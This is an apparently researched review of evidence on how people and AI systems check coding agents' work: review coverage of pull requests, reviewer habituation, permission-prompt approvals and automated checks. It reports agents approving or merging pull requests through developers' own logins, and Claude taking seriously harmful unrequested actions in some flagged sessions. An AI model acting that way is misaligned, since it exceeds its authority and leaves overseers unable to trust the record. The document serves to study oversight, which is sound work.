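Pooling changes across repositories may also skew the comparison. Even when agents and humans contribute to the same list of repositories, agents' changes may come mainly from projects with little review, and human changes from projects with a lot.

The choice of measure greatly changes the figures for both agents and people:

| Changes with no reviewer, by definition | Agents | People |
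|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues: nobody in the thread, all merges pooled, February 2026 | about 12% | about 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: nobody in the thread, average project, whole period | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: nobody except the invoker or author, average project, whole period | 74.6% | 52.0% |
| Duma and colleagues: no comment from any person, shared repositories | 69.9% | 69.2% |
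| Gao and colleagues: no feedback except from bots and the account that opened it, merged changes | 79.0% (people's accounts only) | 19.8% |

Figures for human-written changes range from 14 to 69 per cent, so a figure for agents means little unless the same study measured human-written changes in the same way.

Gao and colleagues found that AI-assisted changes were merged without explicit review more often when they came from newcomers, defined as contributors who owned none of the project's existing lines just before its first AI-assisted pull request, than when they came from the contributors who owned the most code. The paper's summary gives the newcomers' share as about 80 per cent, but the counts in its table come to 87 per cent (11,817 of 13,618). For the main owners, the share was 61 per cent. The gap was smaller for human-written changes, at 23 per cent for non-owners and 15 per cent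 for the main owners.

These AI-generated changes from "non-owners" took an average of about four hours to merge. Strangers to a project normally cannot merge code themselves, so maintainers may have accepted the changes very quickly without comment, or many of the "non-owners" may have been insiders with permission to merge. The second explanation is plausible because Gao and colleagues did not link different usernames belonging to the same person, and because someone can run a project without having written its surviving code. Gao and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that contributors gave AI the easy tasks.

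In some projects, human-written changes are merged without review more often than agent-written ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of fixes for slow software, compared agents' and people's pull requests handled by the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 53 per cent of the human ones. But 61 per cent of the unapproved human changes were merged anyway, mostly by their own authors, compared with 12 per cent of the unapproved agent changes. Overall, about 29 per cent of human pull requests and 8 per cent of agent pull requests were merged without approval.

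The contrast was sharpest at Airbyte, a data-integration project. Its developers merged 136 of their own changes without anyone else's approval, while the project merged only 8 unapproved changes by agents. In crewAI, a project for building AI agents, the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines and closed its pull request after eight days without activity. Four weeks later a developer proposed the same deletion, got a colleague's approval after seven minutes and merged it seven minutes after that. An agent's change can therefore go unmerged because nobody reviews it.

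### Silent pull requests

*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found no comments on 69.8 per cent of agent-authored pull requests to popular Python projects (5,015 of 7,191). Codex wrote 4,557 of the 4,762 that projects had merged or closed, so these figures mostly describe Codex's work. Projects accepted 95.7 per cent of those 4,557.

With no comments to explain why projects accepted or rejected changes, Hasan and colleagues looked for reasons in the code. They used automatic tools to measure complexity, poor coding practice and known types of security flaw in each project before and after the change. For rejected changes, they merged the code into a private copy of the project to measure the effect it would have had. They concluded that none of the three measures explained which changes projects accepted.

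Their figures for Codex do contain a hint that changes were selected for quality. Of its rejected silent changes, 46.6 per cent increased the number of quality problems, compared with 29.8 per cent of the accepted ones. The two figures should have been similar if people had merged and closed these changes blindly. Someone may have read the code without commenting, or automatic tests may have filtered out some of the worse changes, but the comparison is too crude to show which.

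Reading the discussions by hand gives similar results. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 364 merged agent-authored pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars. In 79.1 per cent, they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or corrected the code. Reviewers did one or the other in 15.4 per cent, and the remaining cases were unclear. Reviewers intervened in 29 of 49 changes by Copilot but in only one of 167 by Codex. A change merged without revisions may still have been reviewed, since a reviewer may read a good change and have nothing to add.

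When an agent's pull request is counted as "merged without review", someone may still have read the code without leaving a trace on GitHub, and a person's account usually at least approved the merge. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that automation accounts gave the final approval for only 54 agent-authored pull requests, 0.24 per cent of those merged, and in 33 of these a person had already completed a review.

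An agent running on a developer's computer can often use the developer's GitHub login, so an action from a person's account may not be the person's own. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a fintech startup, searched the transcripts of agents' work for commands to approve or merge pull requests. It found them in several forms, including scripts and loops that worked through lists of pull requests. In GitHub's public record, these approvals look the same as a person's own. Estimates of how many changes people review can therefore be too high. They can also be too low, because people may read changes without leaving a trace, but overcounting probably matters more as agents take over more of the routine steps.

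### Newer figures from public projects

Data from 2026 is scarcer but covers more capable agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied 2,135 public repositories belonging to AI developers and to larger organisations with notable AI projects. It counted only formal reviews by a person other than the pull request's author, made within eight weeks of the pull request. The paper argues that AI companies should have to prove that staff understand AI-written work, so Bodkin and colleagues had a reason to look for declining review.

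Review coverage for changes with no detectable AI involvement stayed at about 80 per cent, roughly its level in early 2024. Coverage was usually lower for changes with signs of AI use, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. In April 2026 the rates were 78.5 and 70.4 per cent respectively. The gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted each repository by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests. This suggests that the shortfall is concentrated in repositories where a few people merge many AI-written changes.

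Review coverage was much lower for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which Bodkin and colleagues call "fleet operators" and analysed separately. A person other than the author reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but 24.1 per cent in March 2026. The accounts' share of all merged changes grew from 4.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 15.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

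These few accounts explain the whole fall in overall coverage. Human review, calculated from the monthly counts, covered 76.8 per cent of merged changes in March 2024 and 71.5 per cent in March 2026. Without the high-volume accounts, the figures are 78.0 and 78.2 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues chose these accounts by volume alone and did not check how much they used AI, so the result is better evidence about mass submission than about AI authorship. The decline was also smaller in repositories active throughout, where coverage for these accounts fell to about 40 per cent.

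A much smaller sample gives a lower figure for agents. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent-authored pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026, all in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. No person other than the author had reviewed 44.3 per cent of them, though chance could move this figure by about six points either way.

The share of pull requests with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3 per cent for Claude Code to 87.5 per cent for Cursor. Account names cannot explain this difference, because both products usually open pull requests under the user's account. Cursor may be more common in teams with an established review process, but the sample is too small to test this.

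### What company data shows

Companies have more reason than hobby projects to require review, and they usually have someone available to do it, but their public statements rarely give a review rate. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites a report by the payments company Stripe that its agents produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week containing no human-written code. The paper treats such statements as measures of adoption. It also cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. By May 2026, time spent in review had grown several times faster than output in that data. This suggests that the review process is strained but does not show how many changes bypass it.

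The best evidence from a company is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a medium-sized business software company. The unnamed company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis or writing. The lead author did the work at Carnegie Mellon University and has since joined Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

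In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 that number had roughly doubled, and about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. Over the study period, which began in January 2024, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, and near the end the company began allowing some changes to be merged with AI review and automatic approval.

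The number of pull requests that people reviewed at the company more than doubled, but the number without human review grew roughly ninefold. The monthly volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that people reviewed rose from about 89 to about 211, and the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

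The argument from volume predicts this pattern, and a changing mix of projects cannot explain it because it appears within one company over time. But this is only one company, and it had unlimited spending on AI tools and a public target that rewarded merging. Developers do not seem to have singled out AI-written code for less review. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those with the AI label were no less likely to have a human reviewer. The share of changes with a human reviewer fell for both AI-labelled and other work, so comparing the two at a single moment would have missed the decline.

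## Whether people look less closely as they gain experience

Researchers have to follow the same reviewers over time to find out whether people read less closely as they get used to coding agents, because coverage figures cannot show this. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* and concluded that they approved more and inspected less as they gained experience. Their data clearly show that approvals rose, but the evidence that habituation caused the rise is much weaker.

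### The same reviewers over seven months

Yu and colleagues used the curated part of AIDev, which covers popular public projects. Each of the 400 people reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests between January and July 2025. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 per person. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews by date into an early and a late half. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1 per cent in the early half to 36.8 per cent in the late half. Both figures are low because in more than half of these reviews the reviewer only commented, without approving the change or requesting another version.

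The study also pooled the reviews and sorted them into tenths by how far along each one came in its reviewer's own sequence. From the first tenth to the last, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent. This gap of 14.5 percentage points is more than twice the gap of 6.7 points between the halves. Averaging the tenths shows how the two fit together:

| Part of each reviewer's sequence | Approved | Requested changes |
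|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 27.9% | 11.2% |
| First five tenths, averaged | 29.3% | 8.9% |
| Last five tenths, averaged | 36.7% | 6.7% |
| Last tenth | 42.4% | 5.6% |

The first and last tenths are the two ends of a gradual climb, while each half mixes low and high points together. If approvals had risen by the same amount at every step, the ends would be nine steps apart and the averages of the halves five, so the larger gap would be 1.8 times the smaller. It is 2.2 times as large because approvals rose fastest near the end. (The paper gives the fall in requests for changes between the halves as 11.2 to 5.6 per cent, but these are its figures for the first and last tenths.)

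Reviewers also commented less. The average review had 1.01 comments on specific lines of code in the first tenth and 0.79 in the last, a fall of 22 per cent. People whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely changed wrote about as many as before.

To check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient with everyone, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same projects. In January, the approval rate was 30.7 per cent for agents' work and 37.8 per cent for people's. By July, the rate for agents had risen to 41.7 per cent. The rate for people fell to 29.1 per cent in June and 22.2 per cent in July, though the July figure comes from only 207 reviews. General leniency would have raised both rates. But these are monthly totals, and too few people had reviewed enough of both kinds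 of work for the study to track individuals. If developers began giving agents the easy tasks and keeping the hard ones, approvals would rise for agents and fall for people even if reviewers' standards stayed the same. The agents' changes did not get smaller over the period, but the size of a change does not reliably indicate its difficulty.

### Habituation or better code

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, they may have been coping with a growing backlog, or they may have stopped paying attention after many uneventful reviews. Yu and colleagues favour the last explanation, mainly because reviewers commented less. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely.

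This test is questionable. People whose trust matched a tool's reliability would also inspect a reliable tool's work less closely. Better code leaves less to comment on. And an approval usually needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so people who approve more often will tend to comment less, however closely they read.

Counting by review instead of by pull request makes the figures still harder to interpret. Suppose a reviewer leaves one comment on an agent's first attempt and one on its second, then approves the third without comment. One review in three is an approval, and the average is 0.67 comments per review. If the agent's next pull request needs only one correction, approvals rise to one in two and comments fall to 0.5 per review. Both figures move in the direction Yu and colleagues found, even though the reviewer read every version with the same care and approved both pull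 requests. Repeated reviews are common in this collection. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found an average of 3.6 human reviews per reviewed pull request from Copilot.

Copilot matters most to the result because it is the only agent whose rise in approvals (9.1 points) was clearly larger than chance would produce. Copilot uses its own account, so the "reviewer" may be the person who invoked it, and some of the comments may be instructions to the agent, like those Duma and colleagues counted. Someone who learns to describe a task better at the start will need fewer such comments later. In that case, experience would be improving the work without making people less attentive.

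The best evidence would be a measure of whether the agents' code improved during those seven months, but Yu and colleagues had none. The code may have improved, since the agents' makers released updates during 2025. The study tried to separate each reviewer's experience from the passage of time, and found that experience predicted approvals better. But the two are hard to separate because a person's twentieth review always comes later than their first.

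Kraishan also measures quality in the same collection, but compares agents with one another, not over time. Within 90 days of merging, projects reverted 6.1 per cent of Codex's changes, 12.5 per cent of Copilot's and 14.5 per cent of Devin's, compared with 11.5 per cent of people's. These counts are rough because they rely on the wording of later commits to the same file, but they allow a crude check on whether reviewers gave more attention to less reliable agents. Codex's pull requests typically got one or two quick reviews, which fits their low revert rate, but Devin's got the same despite having the highest rate. Copilot's got the most scrutiny, which may itself have kept their revert rate down.

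The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the early halves to 13.5 hours in the late ones, but this does not show whether people looked less closely. Someone approving on reflex might respond faster, but most of this time was probably spent in a queue. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers took longer to get to each change and then read it for less time. That is possible, but they could measure only the total. There is also little sign that backlog pushed people toward approval, since reviews that came after a longer wait were not clearly more likely to be approvals.

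Individual reviewers also varied a great deal. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52 per cent became more approving, 28 per cent became stricter and 20 per cent did not change. By chance alone, about 40 per cent would have moved in each direction. The excess of reviewers who became more approving is real, but it reflects a modest drift across the group. It is weak evidence about any one reviewer, because the typical reviewer had only eight or nine reviews in each half, so a single extra approval would move their approval rate by about 12 points.

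### Fewer comments, but no vaguer

If reviewers had stopped thinking about what they read, their comments might have become vaguer as well as rarer. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), two of whose three authors had worked on the first study, tested this on 10,104 comments from the same reviewers and months as that study. It also found that approvals rose, but this is not an independent replication because it used the same reviews.

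The follow-up measured how varied and how predictable each comment's wording was, how often comments mentioned particular files, functions or lines, and whether they asked a question, proposed an action or included code. None of these measures showed a reliable decline with experience. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers commented less often, but their comments did not become less substantive. This fits a reviewer who saves comments for real problems, but also one who reads half the changes properly and approves the rest without a careful look.

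Changes in approval rates helped predict later changes in how technical reviewers' comments were. This was closer to the reverse of what Yu and colleagues had expected, which was that comments would deteriorate before approvals rose and so give teams an early warning. Each person's comments changed over time by more than chance, but in different directions for different people. A classifier built on these changes scored 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 at recognising a reviewer's later comments, barely better than the 0.71 scored by labelling every comment "late", so a team could not rely on it to spot a reviewer who had stopped paying attention.

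### More discussion of agents' code, but fewer comments per line

In some comparisons, reviewers discuss AI-written code more than human-written code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 conversations from 2022 to November 2025 about particular blocks of code in 300 public projects. Conversations started by a human reviewer had 11.8 per cent more rounds if an agent had written the code. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments.

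This count includes the agent's replies and leaves out every change that nobody commented on. Some of the extra rounds come from managing the agent. In one 16-turn conversation, the reviewer put in a lot of effort but spent little of it reading code. The reviewer asked the agent to move part of its work to a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent explained that it could not create it.

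Reviewers' comments on agents' code and human-written code differed more in content than in number. Of their opening comments, 17 per cent asked for an explanation of agents' code, compared with 31 per cent for human-written code. Reviewers were also more likely to tell an agent what to change without asking a question or pointing out a weakness (33 against 12 per cent). They may have cared less about the reasoning behind agents' code, or doubted that an agent could explain it. Zhong and colleagues compared reviews of agents' and humans' code, but did not test whether reviewers' attention changed with experience.

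He and colleagues follow one company over time, separating reviews that include a written comment from "silent" approvals, which don't. The share of pull requests with a commented human review fell from about 39 to 21 per cent over the study, while the share with only a silent approval stayed near 50 per cent. But by April 2026 the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. If the starting shares still applied in early 2025, about 39 of every 100 pull requests then got a commented review and 50 got a silent approval. By April 2026, each 100 had grown to 310, of which about 65 got a commented review and about 150 got a silent approval.

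The median reviewer at the company wrote comments on about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. This seems more like a fixed amount of attention spread over more work than a loss of interest. Reviewers also did not go easier on AI-written code. He and colleagues found that changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9 per cent more human comments than otherwise similar changes.

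The same pattern appears in the public AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied. For changes with no detectable AI use, review coverage held steady, but by June 2026 reviewers left fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. For changes with signs of AI use, the rate was 36 per cent of the early 2024 level. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on that much more code, the rate per line would fall to about 35 per cent of its earlier level. The drop is therefore roughly what growth in the volume of code alone would produce, without any habituation.

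### How depth can fall while coverage rises

Agarwal and colleagues point out that their trend, in which agents' changes were increasingly likely to be reviewed, runs opposite to the one in *Habituation at the Gate*. But they measured whether anybody took part in reviewing a change, while *Habituation at the Gate* covers only people who did take part, and its data ends in July 2025, before most of the rise in coverage. Agarwal and colleagues also found that agents' changes got less discussion than human-written ones, both in total and per line, so more coverage did not mean equally thorough review.

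Suppose a project receives 100 changes from agents each month, and its reviewers look only at the 20 that worry them, leaving three comments on each. When the project makes review compulsory, they treat those 20 as before and approve the other 80 after a quick look, without commenting. Coverage rises from 20 to 100 per cent and the average falls from 3 comments per reviewed change to 0.6, although no change gets less attention than it used to. If this happened to reviewers in the study by Yu and colleagues, the rise in approvals and the fall in comments per review would look just like habituation.

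The same averages could also hide a real loss. If the reviewers have only ten hours a month between them, they can spend 30 minutes on each of the 20 worrying changes or six minutes on each of the 100 changes. Switching to the second approach raises coverage to 100 per cent but cuts the time spent on each worrying change from 30 minutes to six. Researchers could tell these cases apart by measuring review depth over time separately for risky and routine changes, but none of these studies of pull requests did so.

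Reviewers say they draw such distinctions. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents did not reject changes merely because AI wrote them. They said their effort depended on whether a change was limited in scope, came with reasons and evidence of testing, and had somebody who would answer questions and maintain the code later. These answers are consistent with calibrated trust, but they come from self-reports and imagined scenarios. Individual accounts can be less reassuring. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

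Fewer comments would matter little if reviewers still caught the errors, but there is little evidence on whether they do. At the company in the study by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures are coarse and would miss defects that take a long time to appear. However, Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at reading and debugging code. This supports the skill-loss explanation for learners, but experienced reviewers may be less affected.

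### Planted dangers in permission prompts

Researchers can test the effectiveness of review more directly with permission prompts, by replacing a harmless command with one they know to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment. It also reports that in ordinary use, users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval.

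A 97 per cent approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99 per cent of commands if 99 per cent were safe and useful. The contrast with plans shows that the same users do reject some requests. But users often reject a plan just because they want something else built, so the 39 per cent does not measure errors caught.

For the experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a custom environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

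This drop is the clearest sign of habituation in the evidence on coding agents, but habituation during a session explains only part of the failure. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. Some may already have been in the habit of clicking "yes", and others may not have recognised the danger. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, the late group will include more of them, and the drop will look steeper than it would for any one person.

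Trust calibration is a poor justification for reading commands less closely in real work. Suppose that reading a command takes ten seconds of a developer's time, worth about 17 cents, and that a destructive command would cost $10,000. If reading always catches the danger, it is worth the time as long as more than one command in 60,000 is destructive. Fifty safe commands in a row come nowhere near showing that destructive commands are that rare, since such a run would not be surprising even if one command in twenty were dangerous.

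The testers in the experiment, though, had no code or data of their own to lose. Paying little attention may have been reasonable, and developers working on their own projects might pay closer attention. But the testers knew they were being assessed, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the same post says customers who adopted the check produce about 25 per cent more pull requests.

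As of June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. These users deliberately chose to stop checking, perhaps unwisely, which is different from clicking through prompts without paying attention to them.

### From approving each step to stepping in

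Anthropic's earlier *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of experienced users. It found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between one instruction and the next), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

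Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. The Decoder reported the same findings under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four interruptions per hundred turns. Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, about a third supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

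The figures also do not show that individuals changed. The data covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred to work this way from the start. Anthropic adds that the product asks for approval by default, so part of the rise may come from people eventually changing that setting. It also says that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

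Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Unlike the study of pull requests, this comparison measures quality as well as checking, and the results are consistent with trust calibration. However, Anthropic used its own model to judge which tasks succeeded, so a task would count as a success if both the staff and the model overlooked an error in it.

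Data from other companies' use of Anthropic's models is less encouraging. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. If people matched their checking to the difficulty of the work, the share would be higher on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users. A single review at the end could make up for some of the missing approvals, but the data covers isolated actions and would not show such a review.

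## When another AI does the checking

People review less of the work when a team has a second AI system read its code, and also when a developer approves a dangerous command without reading it. Only the team has replaced the human check with another one, and readers can't distinguish the two cases from a figure for human coverage alone.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose influence over what AI systems do, so replacing a human reviewer with an AI supports their argument even if the AI reviews better. Users of the software care more about how many errors get through, and they could be better off with the AI reviewer.

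At the company that He and colleagues followed, people ended up reviewing 68 per cent of pull requests and AI systems 84 per cent, so at least 52 per cent had both kinds of review. Between 16 and 32 per cent had only an AI reviewer, and at most 16 per cent had no reviewer. AI systems therefore reviewed at least half of the pull requests that no person reviewed, which means that AI review replaced much of the lost human review.

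### Who reviews agents' changes

Duma and colleagues recorded AI reviewers as well as human ones in popular public projects up to July 2025. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, the reviewed ones divided as follows:

| Who reviewed | Agent-authored pull requests | Human-authored pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| AI and people | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| People only | 8.1% | 25.2% |

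AI systems were the only reviewers on more than half of the reviewed changes, whether a person or an AI agent had written them. People took part in about 30 per cent of all pull requests of each kind. But when people reviewed an agent's change, an AI system also reviewed it 81 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for human-written changes.

Instructions to an agent made up 25.9 per cent of people's comments on agent-authored pull requests, compared with 1.6 per cent on human-authored ones. Excluding these and a few commands to other automatic tools, people left about 43 comments per hundred agent-authored pull requests and 74 per hundred human-authored ones. These totals include remarks such as "thanks", so the number of comments that assessed the code was lower.

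AI review of agents' work barely existed before 2025. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found fewer than 100 cases in the first quarter of 2025 and roughly 80,000 in the third. Of the 2.8 million agent-authored pull requests they studied up to April 2026, 8.8 per cent had an AI review. The share was higher, about 35 per cent, in the popular projects that Duma and colleagues studied, probably because such projects are more likely to install a reviewing tool.

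In 84 per cent of the cases that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Copilot reviewed its own code in two-thirds of all cases. AI reviews of Claude Code's changes nearly always came from another company's product. A single product can run several models, and two products can share one, so these figures do not measure how often a model reviewed its own work.

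Neither study shows how much human review AI has displaced, because Duma and colleagues compared projects over a single period and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not record human reviews. A one-person project that never had a reviewer gains a check when it installs an AI one.

### Merge rates when only AI reviews

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined the outcomes of 3,109 agent-authored pull requests with review comments. Their main comparison covers the 2,456 that reviewers commented on without approving or formally requesting changes, because every pull request reviewed only by AI fell into this group. Projects merged 45.2 per cent of the pull requests reviewed only by AI (127 of 281) and 68.4 per cent of those reviewed only by people (804 of 1,176). When both took part, the rate was between 61 and 68 per cent.

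Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people, not replace them. That may be good advice, but the merge rates do not establish it. The study did not adjust for the project or for the size or purpose of the changes. People, not AI reviewers, usually decide what to merge, and a human comment is a sign that somebody at the project was interested in the change. Many of the changes without a human comment may have attracted no interest. A fifth of the changes without one were still open, compared with a tenth of those that people had reviewed.

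Some of the "AI reviewers" were security scanners. One of them commented on 36 of the 98 changes that projects closed without merging after AI-only review. A scanner comments when it detects a possible problem, so the changes it comments on are more likely to be bad. Stopping bad changes is also part of a reviewer's job, so a low merge rate could even be a sign of good review.

Chowdhury and colleagues also blame noisy feedback. In 59 of those 98 closed changes, no more than 30 per cent of the AI comments concerned a substantial problem. But they did not make the same count for merged changes, which may have had just as much noise. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier analysis they cite, in which developers acted on 60 per cent of human comments but only 0.9 to 19.2 per cent of those from AI reviewers. Developers can ignore good advice, but a gap that wide suggests they found much of the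 AI feedback unhelpful.

### Whether AI authors and reviewers miss the same errors

A second reviewer helps most when it misses different errors from the first. If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 9 per cent get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 30 per cent still get through.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI author and an AI reviewer from the same model family are close to the second case. They share much of their training, and without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only check the code against itself. If a coding agent misunderstands a shop's refund policy and writes tidy code that carries out the wrong policy, a reviewer that sees only the code has no information showing that the policy is wrong.

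*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 Korean-language programs, tutorials and presentation scripts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two separate Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85. But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82.

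The two models missed the same errors more often than chance would predict. On its own, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been unrelated, the pair should have found about 96, but they found 85. Similar training doesn't have to be the cause, since some errors are hard for any reviewer to spot.

Song's results for code alone also go against the simplest version of the worry. Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 at reviewing programs Claude had written, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided. The automated scoring was rough, though. It matched reviews to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, and many of Claude's reviews were in English, so Claude's score may be too low.

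*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied a simpler task, in which two models judged the same claims. The models wrongly agreed on 13.3 per cent of the false ones. A system that calls in a person only when two models disagree would let all of these through. Models from different families made less correlated errors but still shared some. Earlier research cited in the paper found that more capable models make more similar errors, so using a more capable reviewer will not necessarily make the check more independent.

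The evidence that models simply favour their own code is weaker. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), researchers had models choose between two solutions to a programming problem. When only one solution included documentation, Claude chose it 84 per cent of the time. But it also chose the documented solution 76 per cent of the time when other models had written both. After the researchers removed such differences in style, Claude showed no clear preference for its own code.

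Favoring well-documented code is still a weakness in a reviewer, because wrong code can be well documented. Human reviewers seem to have the same weakness. In the blog posts and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues collected, one developer warns that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard".

### An automated check in place of permission prompts

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Instead of showing permission prompts, Claude Code now sends each action to an automated check, which allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

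The company's main reason was that the check had stopped many more dangerous commands than people had. In its experiment with 1,053 planted commands, the check blocked 937 (89 per cent), while the paid testers refused 13.6 per cent. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Even if developers working on their own projects are several times as careful as these testers, the check would still have done better.

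Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, Claude had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that one of Anthropic's own models graded the harm.

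In this case a company deliberately replaced a human check with an automated one after measuring both and finding the human check much worse. But the change applies to individual actions, not to the finished code. Engineers at Adobe and Nuro, which both use the automated check, still review the resulting pull requests. Anthropic also advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

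### Companies that stopped requiring a human reviewer

Some companies no longer require a person to approve every change. Vercel, which hosts websites and sells AI tools to developers, dropped this requirement for one of its largest repositories, which receives more than 400 pull requests a week. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, people had been approving more than half of these changes without a comment, and 18 per cent in under five minutes.

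Vercel now uses a language model to sort code changes by risk. A person must still approve changes to areas such as logins, payments and security. An AI agent can approve low-risk changes, such as those to styling or documentation, but anyone may still ask for a human review. Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and two of the 513 that had it. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The results show that skipping human review on these changes did little harm, but they don't show what would happen if risky changes skipped it too.

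Unlike the studies of pull requests, Vercel also reports separately on reviews of risky changes. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large risky changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of reviews of risky changes that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 per cent. The new system posts a warning on each risky change, which may account for some of that rise by prompting reviewers to mention security. Freeing up reviewers' time seems to have improved some reviews, but people still approved 11.9 per cent of risky changes with barely a look, compared with 12.4 per cent before.

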